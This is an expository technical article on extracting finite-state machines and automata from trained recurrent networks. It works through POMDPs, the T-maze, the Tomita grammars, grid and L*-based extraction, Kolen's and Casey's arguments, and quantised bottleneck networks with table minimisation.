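# Extracting Finite-State Machines from Recurrent Neural Policies

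## Recurrent policies and finite-state machines

A recurrent policy is a neural network that chooses each action from its current observation and a memory that it updates at every step. The memory is a vector of real numbers, often a hundred or more, and nobody can tell what the network has remembered by looking at the vector. A finite-state machine's memory has only finitely many states, so a person can list them and draw the transitions between them. Extraction methods take a trained recurrent policy and produce a finite-state machine that behaves the same way, or nearly so. Researchers began in the 1990s with networks that recognise simple formal languages. Since the late 2010s, they have also extracted machines from networks that play video games, control physical systems and solve planning problems.

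### Why a policy needs memory

An agent that observes everything relevant about its environment doesn't need memory, but most agents observe less than that. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the game Battleship in which the player learns only whether the last shot hit. A player that can't remember its earlier shots will fire at the same squares again. In general, an environment is partially observable when the history (the sequence of observations and actions so far) predicts what comes next better than the latest observation and action do.

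The standard model of such an environment is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function $R$, and a distribution over starting states. It also has a finite set $Z$ of observations and a function $O$ that assigns an observation to every state. The agent never sees the state $s$, only $O(s)$, and many states can share one observation. A policy for a POMDP may therefore base its choice on the whole history. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimal policies may need infinite memory. Over an unlimited horizon, no algorithm can find an optimal policy for every POMDP.

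A recurrent policy gets by with a running summary of the history. In the notation of Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, the network does three things at each step. It turns the observation $o_t$ into a list of features $f_t$, for instance with convolutional layers if the observation is an image. It updates its memory vector, the hidden state, by

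$$h_{t+1} = \delta(f_t, h_t),$$

and it chooses an action from the hidden state alone, $a_t = \pi(h_t)$, where $\pi$ usually assigns a probability to each action. The update $\delta$ is normally a gated unit such as an LSTM or a GRU, two designs whose gates regulate what enters the memory vector and what stays in it.

Koul and colleagues build their machines from records that pair each action with the hidden state reached after the observation, so the agent observes, updates its hidden state, and then acts. Read literally, $a_t = \pi(h_t)$ would instead have the agent act before $o_t$ has updated that state.

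### A corridor with one thing to remember

A T-shaped maze illustrates the role of memory. The agent starts at the foot of a corridor and sees a cue, left or right with equal probability. It moves forward ten times to a junction, where it must turn in the direction the cue indicated. The cue appears only at the first step, the corridor cells all look alike, and the junction looks the same after either cue. As a POMDP, the maze has 22 states before the final turn (eleven cells for each of two cues) and four observations: cue left, cue right, corridor and junction.

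The task comes from Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001). Bakker wanted a problem whose only real difficulty was the delay between seeing a fact and needing it. A correct turn earned a reward of 4 and a wrong one −0.1. A policy that uses a fixed window of recent observations fails unless the window includes the cue. At the junction, the last ten observations are nine corridor cells and the junction itself, whatever the cue was, so the window must hold at least eleven. If the corridor were one cell longer, eleven would be too few.

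*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) determines how little an agent needs to remember by identifying which histories its policy can treat as the same. Two histories with the same current observation are compatible if the expert being imitated acts the same way after both, and would still do so after every continuation that both can have. Halfway down the corridor, the expert moves forward whether the history began with the left cue or the right cue. The two histories are still incompatible, because both can continue to the junction, where the expert's actions differ. For corridors of up to 80 cells, the policy needs exactly one bit of memory, or two memory values, at every step of the corridor, although no action in the corridor depends on that bit. It needs no memory after the turn.

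Li and colleagues trained GRU policies with a hidden state of 128 real numbers to imitate a scripted expert, and all eight training runs solved the maze at a delay of ten steps. The hidden state holds far more than the one bit about the cue, and looking at the numbers alone doesn't show where that bit is stored.

### Two machines for the same maze

A Moore machine is a finite-state machine in which each state carries one output, here an action. Its parts are a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of observations, a transition function from the current state and observation to the next state, and a function from states to actions. The maze needs four states:

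| State | Action | On cue left | On cue right | On corridor | On junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | forward | A | B | A | C |
| B | forward | – | – | B | D |
| C | turn left | – | – | – | – |
| D | turn right | – | – | – | – |

The machine starts in A, reads the cue, moves to A or B, and only then acts. Dashes mark combinations that never occur. The machine needs at least four states because the maze requires three different actions and "forward" needs two states, one for each possible turn at the junction.

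The order of events affects how many states the machine needs. If the machine acted before taking in the observation, the junction would not yet have affected its state when it had to turn, so it would have to count its steps instead. That takes nine forward states for each cue and two turning states, twenty in all, even if the starting state doubles as one of the nine.

A finite-state controller is a tuple $(N, n_0, \alpha, \eta)$. $N$ is a finite set of memory nodes and $n_0$ is the node in which the controller starts. The action function $\alpha(n, z)$ gives a probability for each action from the current node *and* the current observation, and the memory update $\eta(n, z)$ gives the next node, possibly at random, from the same two things. For the maze two nodes are enough:

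| Node | Cue left | Cue right | Corridor | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | forward, stay in 0 | forward, go to 1 | forward, stay in 0 | turn left |
| 1 | – | – | forward, stay in 1 | turn right |

Node 0 serves both as the starting node and as the memory of a left cue.

With a single node the controller has no memory at all and its action depends only on the current observation. At the junction it turns left with some probability $p$ and right with some probability $q$, where $p + q \le 1$, and these are the same numbers whichever cue appeared. Since each cue comes up half the time, the chance of a correct turn is

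$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}q \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Neither randomising nor any amount of training helps. With Bakker's rewards, the best such agent averages 1.95 at the junction instead of 4. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a variant of the maze with no final step, where an agent that has lost the cue chooses each side with probability one half and gets half of the optimal value.

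In a Moore machine, the state alone determines the action, whereas a finite-state controller chooses it using both the node and the current observation, possibly with some randomness. The controller is smaller because it doesn't need to store what the current observation already shows, such as being at the junction. A deterministic controller can be converted into a Moore machine by making a state for each pair of updated node and action just chosen. Two nodes and three actions give six possible pairs, and the four that occur in the maze are the states A, B, C and D.

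The literature does not use the terms "finite-state controller", "Moore machine" and "Mealy machine" consistently. In automata theory, a Moore machine's output depends only on its state, while a Mealy machine's output also depends on its input. Amato, Bonet and Zilberstein, in *Finite-State Controllers Based on Mealy Machines for Centralized and Decentralized POMDPs* (2010), wrote that the controllers in use until then were Moore machines and argued that Mealy machines were more powerful. *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) still defines a controller in which actions are drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the node but not on the observation. Carr, Jansen and Topcu, in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), call their controllers an extension of Moore machines, but let the action depend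 on the observation and the memory update depend on the action taken. Node counts from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Memory can record what the agent did as well as what it saw. Carr and colleagues give an example with five states, three of which look identical, in which the agent must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one node can only choose between "up" and "down" with fixed probabilities. A controller with two nodes meets the requirement by alternating, choosing "up" in one node and "down" in the other, so its current node records the agent's last action.

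### From a trained network to a machine

Small discrete memories are often hard to learn directly, which is why it can make sense to train a network with 128 memory numbers and then look for two nodes inside it, even though two nodes are enough to solve the maze. Bakker also tried a table-based learner with a single memory bit that it could switch on and off, which is all the maze requires. It did worst of the three methods compared, while the LSTM network succeeded in every run for corridors of up to 50 steps. When Li and colleagues replaced the continuous hidden state with a discrete memory of sixteen values and trained it by plain imitation, one run in eight solved the ten-step maze. Also training it to predict later expert actions raised that to eight in eight, but every run still failed at a hundred steps. Koul and colleagues report that they could not train well-performing discrete-memory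 networks from scratch on Atari video games. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) does describe two algorithms that recover an optimal policy for the T-maze by learning an automaton from recorded data. For larger problems, though, the usual approach is to train a continuous network and make it finite afterwards.

All extraction methods follow roughly the same steps. They first run the trained policy in its environment and record the observations, the actions and, if the method looks inside the network, the hidden states. Next, they group the recorded hidden states or histories into finitely many classes, each of which becomes a state of the machine. Koul and colleagues do the grouping with a quantised bottleneck, a small network that encodes the hidden state as a few discrete values. Hudák and colleagues treat the policy as a black box and use only observations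 and actions. The methods then tabulate the transitions, recording the next class and the policy's action for each class and observation. Finally, they simplify the table.

The main tool for that last step is minimisation, which merges two states of a machine if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both. This gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour.

That definition assumes a complete table, but a table filled from recordings has blanks. In the maze, every recorded run reaches the junction after exactly ten moves, so none shows a junction after six. Suppose the grouping has produced a separate state for each cue and each cell, 22 in all, because the hidden state drifts a little as the agent walks. A procedure that can fill the blanks with any entries can merge these into the four-state machine above. It can also produce a different four-state machine in which A and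 B swap places at every corridor cell. After nine swaps, a left cue has put this machine in B, so B turns left at the junction and A turns right. Both machines reproduce every recorded step, but in a corridor one cell longer, the second turns the wrong way every time. Only recordings from corridors of different lengths could show which machine resembles the network. The size of the minimised machine doesn't help, since both have four states.

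People extract machines for three purposes, and a machine that serves one of them may be useless for another. Koul and colleagues mainly wanted to understand what a network remembers and whether it uses its memory at all. A finite-state controller suits this purpose because each node defines a stationary policy, as *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) puts it, meaning that as long as the controller stays in one node, it responds to a given observation in the same way. A reader can go through the nodes one at a time and ask what part of the history each stands for. In the maze, node 1 stands for "the cue was right". The machine has to be small enough to read and faithful to the network, since otherwise the reader learns nothing about the network.

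Carr and colleagues wanted to verify the policy. A controller and a POMDP together form a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left in it, whose states are pairs of an environment state and a memory node. The maze and its two-node controller give at most 44 such pairs before the turn, and model checking can compute the exact probability of success from a finite set of states like this. A recurrent policy's hidden state ranges over infinitely many vectors, so in practice researchers estimate the policy's value by simulation. The guarantee from model checking covers only the extracted machine in the modelled environment, not the network. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, stress that such proofs concern the model and not the actual system.

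Hudák and colleagues aim to replace the network with the machine, using the network only to find a good controller. The machine is then judged by its own expected reward or probability of reaching the goal, rather than by how closely it resembles the network. It may perform just as well when some of its choices differ from the network's. Even if it copies nearly all of them, it can still lose the reward if it doesn't retain the cue.

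## Networks that recognise simple languages: the first extractions

Researchers first extracted machines from networks that read a string of symbols and then accepted or rejected it, rather than choosing actions. They knew beforehand which deterministic finite automaton (DFA) a correctly trained network should match. A DFA is a Moore machine with two outputs, accept and reject, in which only the output after the last symbol counts. A set of strings is a regular language if some DFA accepts exactly those strings.

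The standard test cases are seven simple languages over the symbols 0 and 1, which Tomita proposed in 1982. Koul and colleagues later tested their quantised bottlenecks on them.

| Tomita grammar | Accepted strings | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 0s anywhere after an odd run of 1s | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 | 4 |
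| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 3 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any of these may be missing) | 5 |

The automaton for grammar 4 tracks how many consecutive 0s it has just read. Three states stand for none, one and two, and a fourth, rejecting state holds every string that already contains 000. Grammar 6 needs only three states, one for each remainder, but it is harder on a network's memory. A 1 resets the count in grammar 4, which can also clear any small error in the hidden state. Every symbol in a grammar 6 string affects the answer, so the network must keep the count accurate however long the string gets.

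### Cutting the hidden states into cells

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe an extraction method that Giles and colleagues had introduced in 1992. Their networks were tiny by present standards. Each had $N$ memory values between 0 and 1, with $N$ equal to four or eight, and a separate set of weights for each symbol. On reading symbol $k$ the network computes

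$$h_i' = g\Big(\sum_j W_{ijk}\,h_j\Big),$$

where $g$ is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One of the memory values doubles as the output, and the network accepts if it ends above 0.5. When Omlin and Giles trained a network with four memory values on grammar 4 and plotted its hidden states, the points fell into clumps. They guessed that groups of clumps corresponded to the states of the automaton.

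The method doesn't look for the clumps directly. It divides the range of each memory value into $q$ equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into $q^N$ cells, and then explores:

1. Start from the network's initial hidden state. Its cell is the machine's starting state.
2. Feed in each symbol in turn and see which cell the new hidden state lands in.
3. If no earlier string has reached that cell, add it to the machine as a state and keep the exact vector that arrived there. All further transitions out of the cell start from this vector.
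4. If an earlier string has reached it, add only the transition.
5. Stop when no new cells turn up, and minimise the result.

Only the cells that the search reaches cost anything, which is why the method is feasible at all with eight memory values.

For example, a made-up network has a single memory value $m$, which starts at 1. The network multiplies $m$ by 0.8 when it reads a 0 and by $-0.8$ when it reads a 1. It accepts if $m$ is positive, so it accepts exactly the strings with an even number of 1s. Cutting the range from −1 to 1 in half gives a positive cell and a negative cell. From the starting value, a 0 leads to 0.8, in the positive cell, and a 1 leads to −0.8, in the negative cell. From −0.8, a 0 leads to −0.64, still in the negative cell, and a 1 leads to 0.64, back in the positive cell. These transitions form the correct two-state automaton. Using eight intervals instead of two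 gives four states, which minimisation merges into the same two.

Omlin and Giles found that, for real networks, different values of $q$ can yield different automata even after minimisation. Several of these automata may classify the whole training set correctly but disagree on other strings. Omlin and Giles preferred the smallest $q$ whose automaton fits the training data.

The networks were also imperfect copies of the automata they had learned from. Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks with eight memory values on a random language whose smallest DFA has ten states. After training on 1,000 strings, the networks misclassified 0.84% of the strings of up to 15 symbols, but about 4.6% of random strings of 100 or 1,000 symbols. Omlin and Giles attributed this to an internal representation that becomes less stable as the string gets longer. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines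 and Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that one can still extract the correct automaton from a network that fails on long strings. This is useful to someone who wants only the language, but the automaton is then a better recogniser than the network and so wrongly describes what the network does on long strings.

### Is the machine really in the network?

Kolen (1993) argued in *Fool's Gold* that such extractions could be illusions. His argument used the definition behind minimisation, which treats two states as the same if they give the same outputs for every future input sequence. A grid cell groups vectors that are close together, but these can still lead to different outputs later.

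Kolen demonstrated this with a network of three memory values that outputs A or B according to the sign of the first. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps the points lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and after fifty they had spread over the full range of hidden states that the network visits. No grid fixes this, because vectors in the same cell eventually separate under identical input, however small the cell. The extracted machine then looks random although the network is not, and Kolen thought it was probably intractable to tell a random machine with few states from a deterministic one with very many.

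Kolen also argued that the way an observer divides up a system's states can decide what kind of machine is found. In his example, an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and writes down "r" or "l" at regular intervals, depending on which side of a line the dot is on. Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. Together, the sentences from wheels of every speed form a context-free language that no finite-state machine can recognise, because the number of l's depends on the number of r's, which has no upper limit. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce a context-sensitive language, which is more complex. Kolen concluded that it is the researcher's bias that makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton.

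The wheel is a weaker argument than the exploding ball because its complexity comes from pooling wheels of all speeds. A single wheel produces at most three different sentences, and any finite list of sentences is a regular language. A trained recogniser also differs from a wheel in that training, rather than the observer, fixes what counts as accepting. The observer can choose only how to divide the hidden states, and anyone can check the resulting machine against the network's outputs.

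Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, supplied the main theoretical result on the other side. He assumes two things. The hidden state suffers a small error at every step, such as a computer's rounding error, and the network nevertheless performs the computation of some finite-state machine. From this he proves that the network must organise its hidden states to mimic the smallest such machine. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* spells out what this means: the space contains disjoint closed regions, one for each state of the machine, and each region has an interior, so there is room for error around the points inside it. If $X_j$ is the region for state $j$, and the machine goes from state $j$ to state $i$ on symbol $k$, then

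$$f_k(X_j) \subseteq X_i,$$

where $f_k$ is the network's update on symbol $k$. Every vector in the first region has to land in the second.

The one-value network above shows that Casey's result depends on the noise assumption. After $n$ symbols, $m$ is $0.8^n$ or $-0.8^n$, so its sign is always right, but its size shrinks towards zero. With an error of up to 0.01 at each step, the sign can be wrong after fourteen symbols. The network also has no pair of regions of Casey's kind. Closed regions for "even" and "odd" that the network never leaves while reading 0s would both have to contain 0, the limit of $0.8^n$ and $-0.8^n$. A network that pushed $m$ back close to 1 or −1 after every symbol would have both regions and could read strings of any length despite small errors.

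For networks that meet Casey's assumptions, the theorem answers Kolen's objection. Vectors in the same region may still move apart, but they give the same outputs for any future input, so they are one state by Kolen's own definition. The choice of partition also doesn't matter once it is fine enough that no cell overlaps two regions, because minimisation then always gives the same automaton. Tiňo and colleagues report that a finite number of equal-sized cells is always enough under these assumptions, which makes the grid method sound in principle.

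A trained network may not meet Casey's conditions, because they must hold for strings of every length and training covers only a finite set. The networks of Omlin and Giles, whose errors rose with length, evidently did not meet them in full. Casey's result also doesn't help in choosing $q$, which depends on where the network's regions lie. It shows that extraction can find a real machine when the network contains one, but leaves open how often trained networks do. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) still called it unclear whether a network trained on a formal language can be reduced to the corresponding machine. It cites a finding that noise during training, together with suitable regularisation, drives memory values close to binary, which would bring a network closer to what Casey assumes.

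The kind of noise also affects which languages a network can recognise. Casey stated as a corollary that noisy networks with finitely many memory values can perform only finite-state computations. In *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998), he acknowledged that the proof was technically wrong and corrected it by stating the underlying theorem more generally. Maass and Sontag, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions cannot recognize arbitrary regular languages*, considered noise that can move the hidden state anywhere in a large part of the space in one step. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so there is always some chance that an error will move the hidden state from one region into another. They show that, under such noise, there are many regular languages that no recurrent network can recognise.

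Kolen allowed one exception to his criticism. If an engineer trains a network only to obtain a finite-state machine and then discards the network, its actual dynamics may not matter.

### Learning the automaton by queries

The grid method is impractical for larger networks because it produces too many cells. Dividing each of 100 memory values into just two intervals gives $2^{100}$ cells. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) instead learned the automaton from the network's answers to queries.

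The learner is L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. It makes two kinds of query. In a membership query, it submits a string and gets back the string's label, accept or reject. In an equivalence query, it submits an automaton and gets back a confirmation or a counterexample, a string that the automaton labels wrongly.

L\* keeps a table of strings that lead to states, and tells the states apart by what happens after various endings. For the language of strings with an even number of 1s, the empty ending is enough:

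| String | Label | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | first state, "even" |
| 0 | accept | same label as the empty string, so 0 leads back to "even" |
| 1 | reject | no state has this label yet, so add a state, "odd" |
| 10 | reject | same label as 1, so 0 leads from "odd" back to "odd" |
| 11 | accept | same label as the empty string, so 1 leads from "odd" to "even" |

After five membership queries every state has a transition for every symbol. L\* submits the two-state automaton, and the equivalence query confirms it.

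L\* needs counterexamples when two different states look alike at first. Suppose the language is "the number of 1s is divisible by three". The strings 1, 10 and 11 are all rejected, so L\* proposes an automaton that rejects every string containing a 1. The string 111 is a counterexample. L\* then adds the ending "1" to its table and checks each string with that ending attached. Adding it to 1 gives 11, which is rejected, while adding it to 11 gives 111, which is accepted, so 1 and 11 must lead to different states. The next proposal has three states and is correct.

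When a network is the teacher, answering a membership query only requires running the network on the string. An equivalence query is probably intractable, because the network may differ from the automaton proposed by L\* only on an untested string. Weiss and colleagues approximate it by building a second, rough automaton from the network's hidden states, much as Omlin and Giles did, but starting with the entire space as a single cell. They then step through the two automata in parallel. If the network's label for a string differs from the proposal's, that string is a counterexample. If one cell corresponds to two different states of the proposal, the proposal or the partition into cells must be wrong. Because L\* only proposes minimal automata, some ending is accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other. They add this ending to the strings that led to the cell and run the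 results through the network. If any of the network's labels differ from the proposal's, they have a counterexample. If the labels all match, the cell contains hidden states that behave differently and has to be split.

In the even-1s example, the empty string and the string 1 both land in the single cell, while the proposal puts them in "even" and "odd". With the empty ending, the network accepts the empty string and rejects 1, as the proposal does, so the cell is too coarse. Weiss and colleagues usually split cells with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary as far as possible from the points on either side. Each such split adds one cell. The first split is more drastic and cuts along the ten memory values that differ most, because otherwise the procedure tends to stop at automata that are too small.

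This addresses Kolen's complaint, because the partition isn't fixed in advance and is refined only when two actual strings show that it needs to be. Every state of the final automaton is also based on the network's behaviour on actual inputs, so the automaton is never more complicated than the network's language. It can be too simple, though, because the proposal and the rough automaton can agree with each other without either agreeing with the network.

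The method recovered the correct automaton from all seven networks trained on the Tomita grammars, taking less than two seconds for each. These were two-layer GRU networks with a hidden size of 100. Weiss and colleagues then trained GRU and LSTM networks on 54 random languages of varying size. In 36 cases, the extracted automaton recognised exactly the language the network had been trained on. In one case, extraction stopped too early and produced a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. For GRU networks trained on ten-state languages over three letters, most extracted automata had ten or eleven states and agreed with the network on at least 99.8% of random strings, even at a length of 1,000. On the same networks, the grid method with $q = 2$ could not finish within 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

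The cases where the network had learned the wrong language are more informative. One LSTM, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds the method found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start. Another network was trained on balanced parentheses, a language that no DFA can fully capture. Each counterexample led L\* to add one more level of nesting to its DFA, up to eight levels, until one revealed an unbalanced string that the network accepted, even though it had classified all of its some 44,000 training strings correctly.

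The email network also shows the method's limit, because extraction exposed a fault in the network but produced no usable automaton. After 178 seconds, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to random. L\* has no tolerance for noise, so when a network generalises badly, the automaton keeps growing to reproduce every quirk. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent this network.

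### What changes when the network is a policy

A policy chooses among several actions, so the labels accept and reject are not enough. This is the easiest obstacle to remove, because the L\* table can hold actions instead, which makes the result a Moore machine. A stochastic policy needs an extra step, such as always taking its most probable action, because L\* only works if the same query always gets the same answer.

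Observations cause more trouble because L\* tries every symbol from every state. This is fine with two symbols and workable with the 38 characters of the email task, but a camera or video game can produce far too many different images to try them all. Someone must first group the images into a manageable number of classes, and the right classes depend on what information the policy uses.

L\* would also query the network on observation sequences that the environment never produces. In the T-maze, these include sequences where a second cue appears halfway down the corridor, or where the junction comes first. The network will return an action, but it was never trained to return a sensible one in these cases. An exact learner must still reproduce that action and may add many states to do so, as with the email network. This is a strength for strings, since any string is a legitimate input and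 a strange answer is an error, but for a policy it can fill the machine with behaviour that will never occur. Koul and colleagues also objected that both gridding and querying produce a separate machine that serves only as a proxy for the network and can't be fine-tuned as part of it.

Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, handle infinitely many possible inputs by combining automata learning with abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that replaces a complicated set of values with a simple shape enclosing it. They use a box, which has one interval for each dimension. Each transition in their automaton has a box as its label instead of a symbol, and the automaton takes the transition whenever the input lies inside the box. They learn only from recorded runs, so impossible inputs aren't a problem. The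 algorithm first arranges the runs in a tree, where sequences share a branch as long as their inputs fall into the same classes. If two runs that share a branch begin with 1.4 and 3.39, the branch is labelled with the interval from 1.4 to 3.39. The algorithm then merges tree nodes whose hidden states point in nearly the same direction, if both nodes accept or both reject.

To test this, Slimi and colleagues rewrote the Tomita grammars for real numbers. Numbers between −10 and 0 replace one symbol and numbers between 0 and 10 replace the other, so grammar 4, for example, forbids three negative numbers in a row. The automata agreed with the networks on between 63% and 99% of sequences, about 82% on average, and had between 7 and 43 states where five or fewer would be enough. In most mistakes, the automaton rejected a sequence that the network accepted. Slimi and colleagues blame this on too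 few recordings, as they used 1,000 sequences of at most 20 numbers. Even on the original grammars, which have only two symbols, the automata agreed completely with the networks on just five of the seven.

The harder restriction is that the user must choose the classes of inputs beforehand. If the classes are too coarse, two runs with the same classes can end in different outputs, and the tree can't represent both. The choice is easy for the rewritten grammars because only the sign of each number matters, but nobody knows in advance how to divide the inputs of a policy that sees images.

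## Quantised bottlenecks tested on tasks with known answers

Slimi and colleagues had the user divide a network's inputs into classes, whereas Koul and colleagues used training to find the division for both observations and hidden states. They trained small networks to turn each vector into a code with finitely many values, then inserted these networks into the policy. The policy can still run with the codes in place, so they could measure directly how much the coding reduces performance. Before moving on to video games, they tested the method on tasks for which they already knew the smallest correct machine.

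### Codes with three values

An autoencoder consists of an encoder $E$, which turns a vector $x$ into a code, and a decoder $D$, which tries to rebuild $x$ from the code. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt vector is close to the original. Koul and colleagues round the code before it reaches the decoder, so the output is

$$b(x) = D(\text{quantize}(E(x))).$$

They call this a quantised bottleneck network. Each unit of the code takes the value −1, 0 or 1, which they hoped people could interpret as a negative, absent or positive influence. Four units allow $3^4 = 81$ codes and eight units allow 6,561. The code can be longer than the vector it replaces. In one set of experiments, ten memory values go into sixteen code units, and only the rounding loses information.

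The encoder's outputs have to lie between −1 and 1. The usual choice for this is the S-shaped function tanh, but its slope at 0 is 1, so training easily pushes a unit away from 0 and the middle value becomes hard to produce. Koul and colleagues instead use a function from earlier work on three-valued units,

$$\varphi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x),$$

whose slope is

$$\varphi'(x) = 1.5\left(\frac{1}{\cosh^2 x} - \frac{1}{\cosh^2 3x}\right).$$

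At $x = 0$ both fractions equal 1, so the slope is 0. Close to 0 the function is very flat and behaves like $4x^3$. An input of 0.2 gives about 0.03, while tanh gives 0.20. If the code is rounded to the nearest value, $\varphi$ turns every input between about −0.79 and 0.79 into 0, compared with −0.55 to 0.55 for tanh. The flatness also steadies training because the correction that reaches a unit's input is multiplied by the slope, so a unit near 0 hardly moves unless many errors push it in the same direction. Plain tanh can work too, and *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) uses it in a bottleneck of the same design.

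Rounding creates a second problem for training. Gradient descent depends on how the error changes when a number in the network changes slightly, but a slight change before rounding usually makes no difference, since 0.40 and 0.41 both become 0. The derivative of the rounding step is 0 except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist, so gradient descent would never adjust the encoder. Koul and colleagues solve this with a straight-through gradient. The network rounds as usual when it runs, but the training procedure treats the derivative as 1.

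Suppose the code has one unit, the decoder multiplies it by 0.9, and the number to rebuild is 0.9. The encoder's output $y$ is 0.4, which rounds to 0, so the rebuilt number is 0 and the squared error is 0.81. The true derivative of the error with respect to $y$ is 0. The straight-through derivative is

$$2\,(0 - 0.9)\times 0.9 = -1.62,$$

and a gradient step of size 0.1 raises $y$ to 0.56. This rounds to 1, and the decoder now returns exactly 0.9.

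Training doesn't always go this well, because the straight-through gradient is a biased estimate of the error's true gradient. Hudák and colleagues list this bias as a weakness of quantised bottlenecks and use Gumbel-softmax instead.

### Building the codes into the policy

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Train a recurrent policy in the usual way.
2. Run it and record the features $f_t$ and hidden states $h_t$.
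3. Train one bottleneck, $b_f$, to rebuild the features and another, $b_h$, to rebuild the hidden states.
4. Insert $b_f$ between the features and the recurrent unit, and $b_h$ between the recurrent unit's output and its input at the next step.
5. If the policy now performs worse, fine-tune it on the original recordings.
6. Run the resulting network and tabulate the transitions between codes.
7. Minimise the table.

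Step 3 is fast because each bottleneck handles one vector at a time and doesn't have to learn anything about the order of events. According to the README for the authors' code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Moore Machine Networks (MMN)* (2018), the program inserts $b_h$ into the policy after every round of training, tests it in the environment, and saves the version that performs best. The choice of $b_h$ therefore depends on the policy's score as well as on how accurately the bottleneck rebuilds the vectors.

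In step 5, the network learns to match the original policy's probabilities for all actions. Koul and colleagues found this much more stable than training the network to choose the same action. That makes sense, because when the original policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, they are almost equally likely, but training on only the chosen action would count the other as wrong.

After step 4, the network always continues from the vector that the decoder rebuilds, not from its own hidden state. If two histories lead to slightly different hidden states with the same code, the decoder produces the same vector for both before the next update, and the network can't distinguish them from then on. This deals with Kolen's objection that vectors in one grid cell can drift apart under identical input. However, the bottleneck changes the policy, so the new policy has to be tested to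 see if it still behaves like the original.

The bottleneck can improve a network. In the one-value network that detects an even number of 1s, rounding after every symbol would turn 0.8 into 1 and −0.8 into −1, so the value would no longer shrink towards 0. The extracted machine would then not show the original network's failures on long strings.

### Minimising a table with gaps

In step 6, Koul and colleagues record the previous hidden-state code, the incoming feature code, the new hidden-state code and the action. If $p$ different hidden-state codes and $q$ different feature codes occur, the transition table has $p$ rows and $q$ columns. The table stays manageable because most of the possible codes never occur. Many of its cells stay blank because their row and column codes never occur together.

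For minimisation, Koul and colleagues cite a procedure that Paull and Unger published in 1959 for circuits with incomplete tables. Ebersole and Lecoq describe the procedure in *A Computer Program for Simplifying Incompletely Specified Sequential Machines* (1968). They programmed it at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and used it to design support equipment for the central computer of the Mariner 1966 spacecraft.

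A small table based on the T-maze shows the steps. It leaves out the cues and assumes that the recordings produced six states:

| State | Action | On corridor | On junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | forward | 3 | – |
| 3 | forward | – | 6 |
| 4 | forward | – | – |
| 5 | turn left | – | – |
| 6 | turn right | – | – |

The procedure first looks for compatible pairs, which are pairs of states that no recorded transition requires to be kept separate. States 1 and 3 are incompatible because the junction leads to a left turn from one and a right turn from the other. States 1 and 2 are then also incompatible, because a corridor cell leads from them to states 1 and 3. The procedure repeats this check until it finds no more conflicts. States 2 and 3 are compatible because no column has an entry for both. State 4, where a recording broke off, is compatible with states 1, 2 and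 3.

Next, the procedure combines compatible pairs into the largest possible sets, here {1, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {5} and {6}. It then chooses sets to become the new machine's states, so that every old state belongs to at least one of them. For each chosen set and each observation, the recorded next states must also lie together in one chosen set, because otherwise the new machine would have no single next state. The largest sets don't always meet this condition. In Ebersole and Lecoq's six-state example, the sets {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6} cover all the states, but one input leads from the larger set to states 3 and 6, which are in different sets. They have to split the larger set, which gives a machine with three states.

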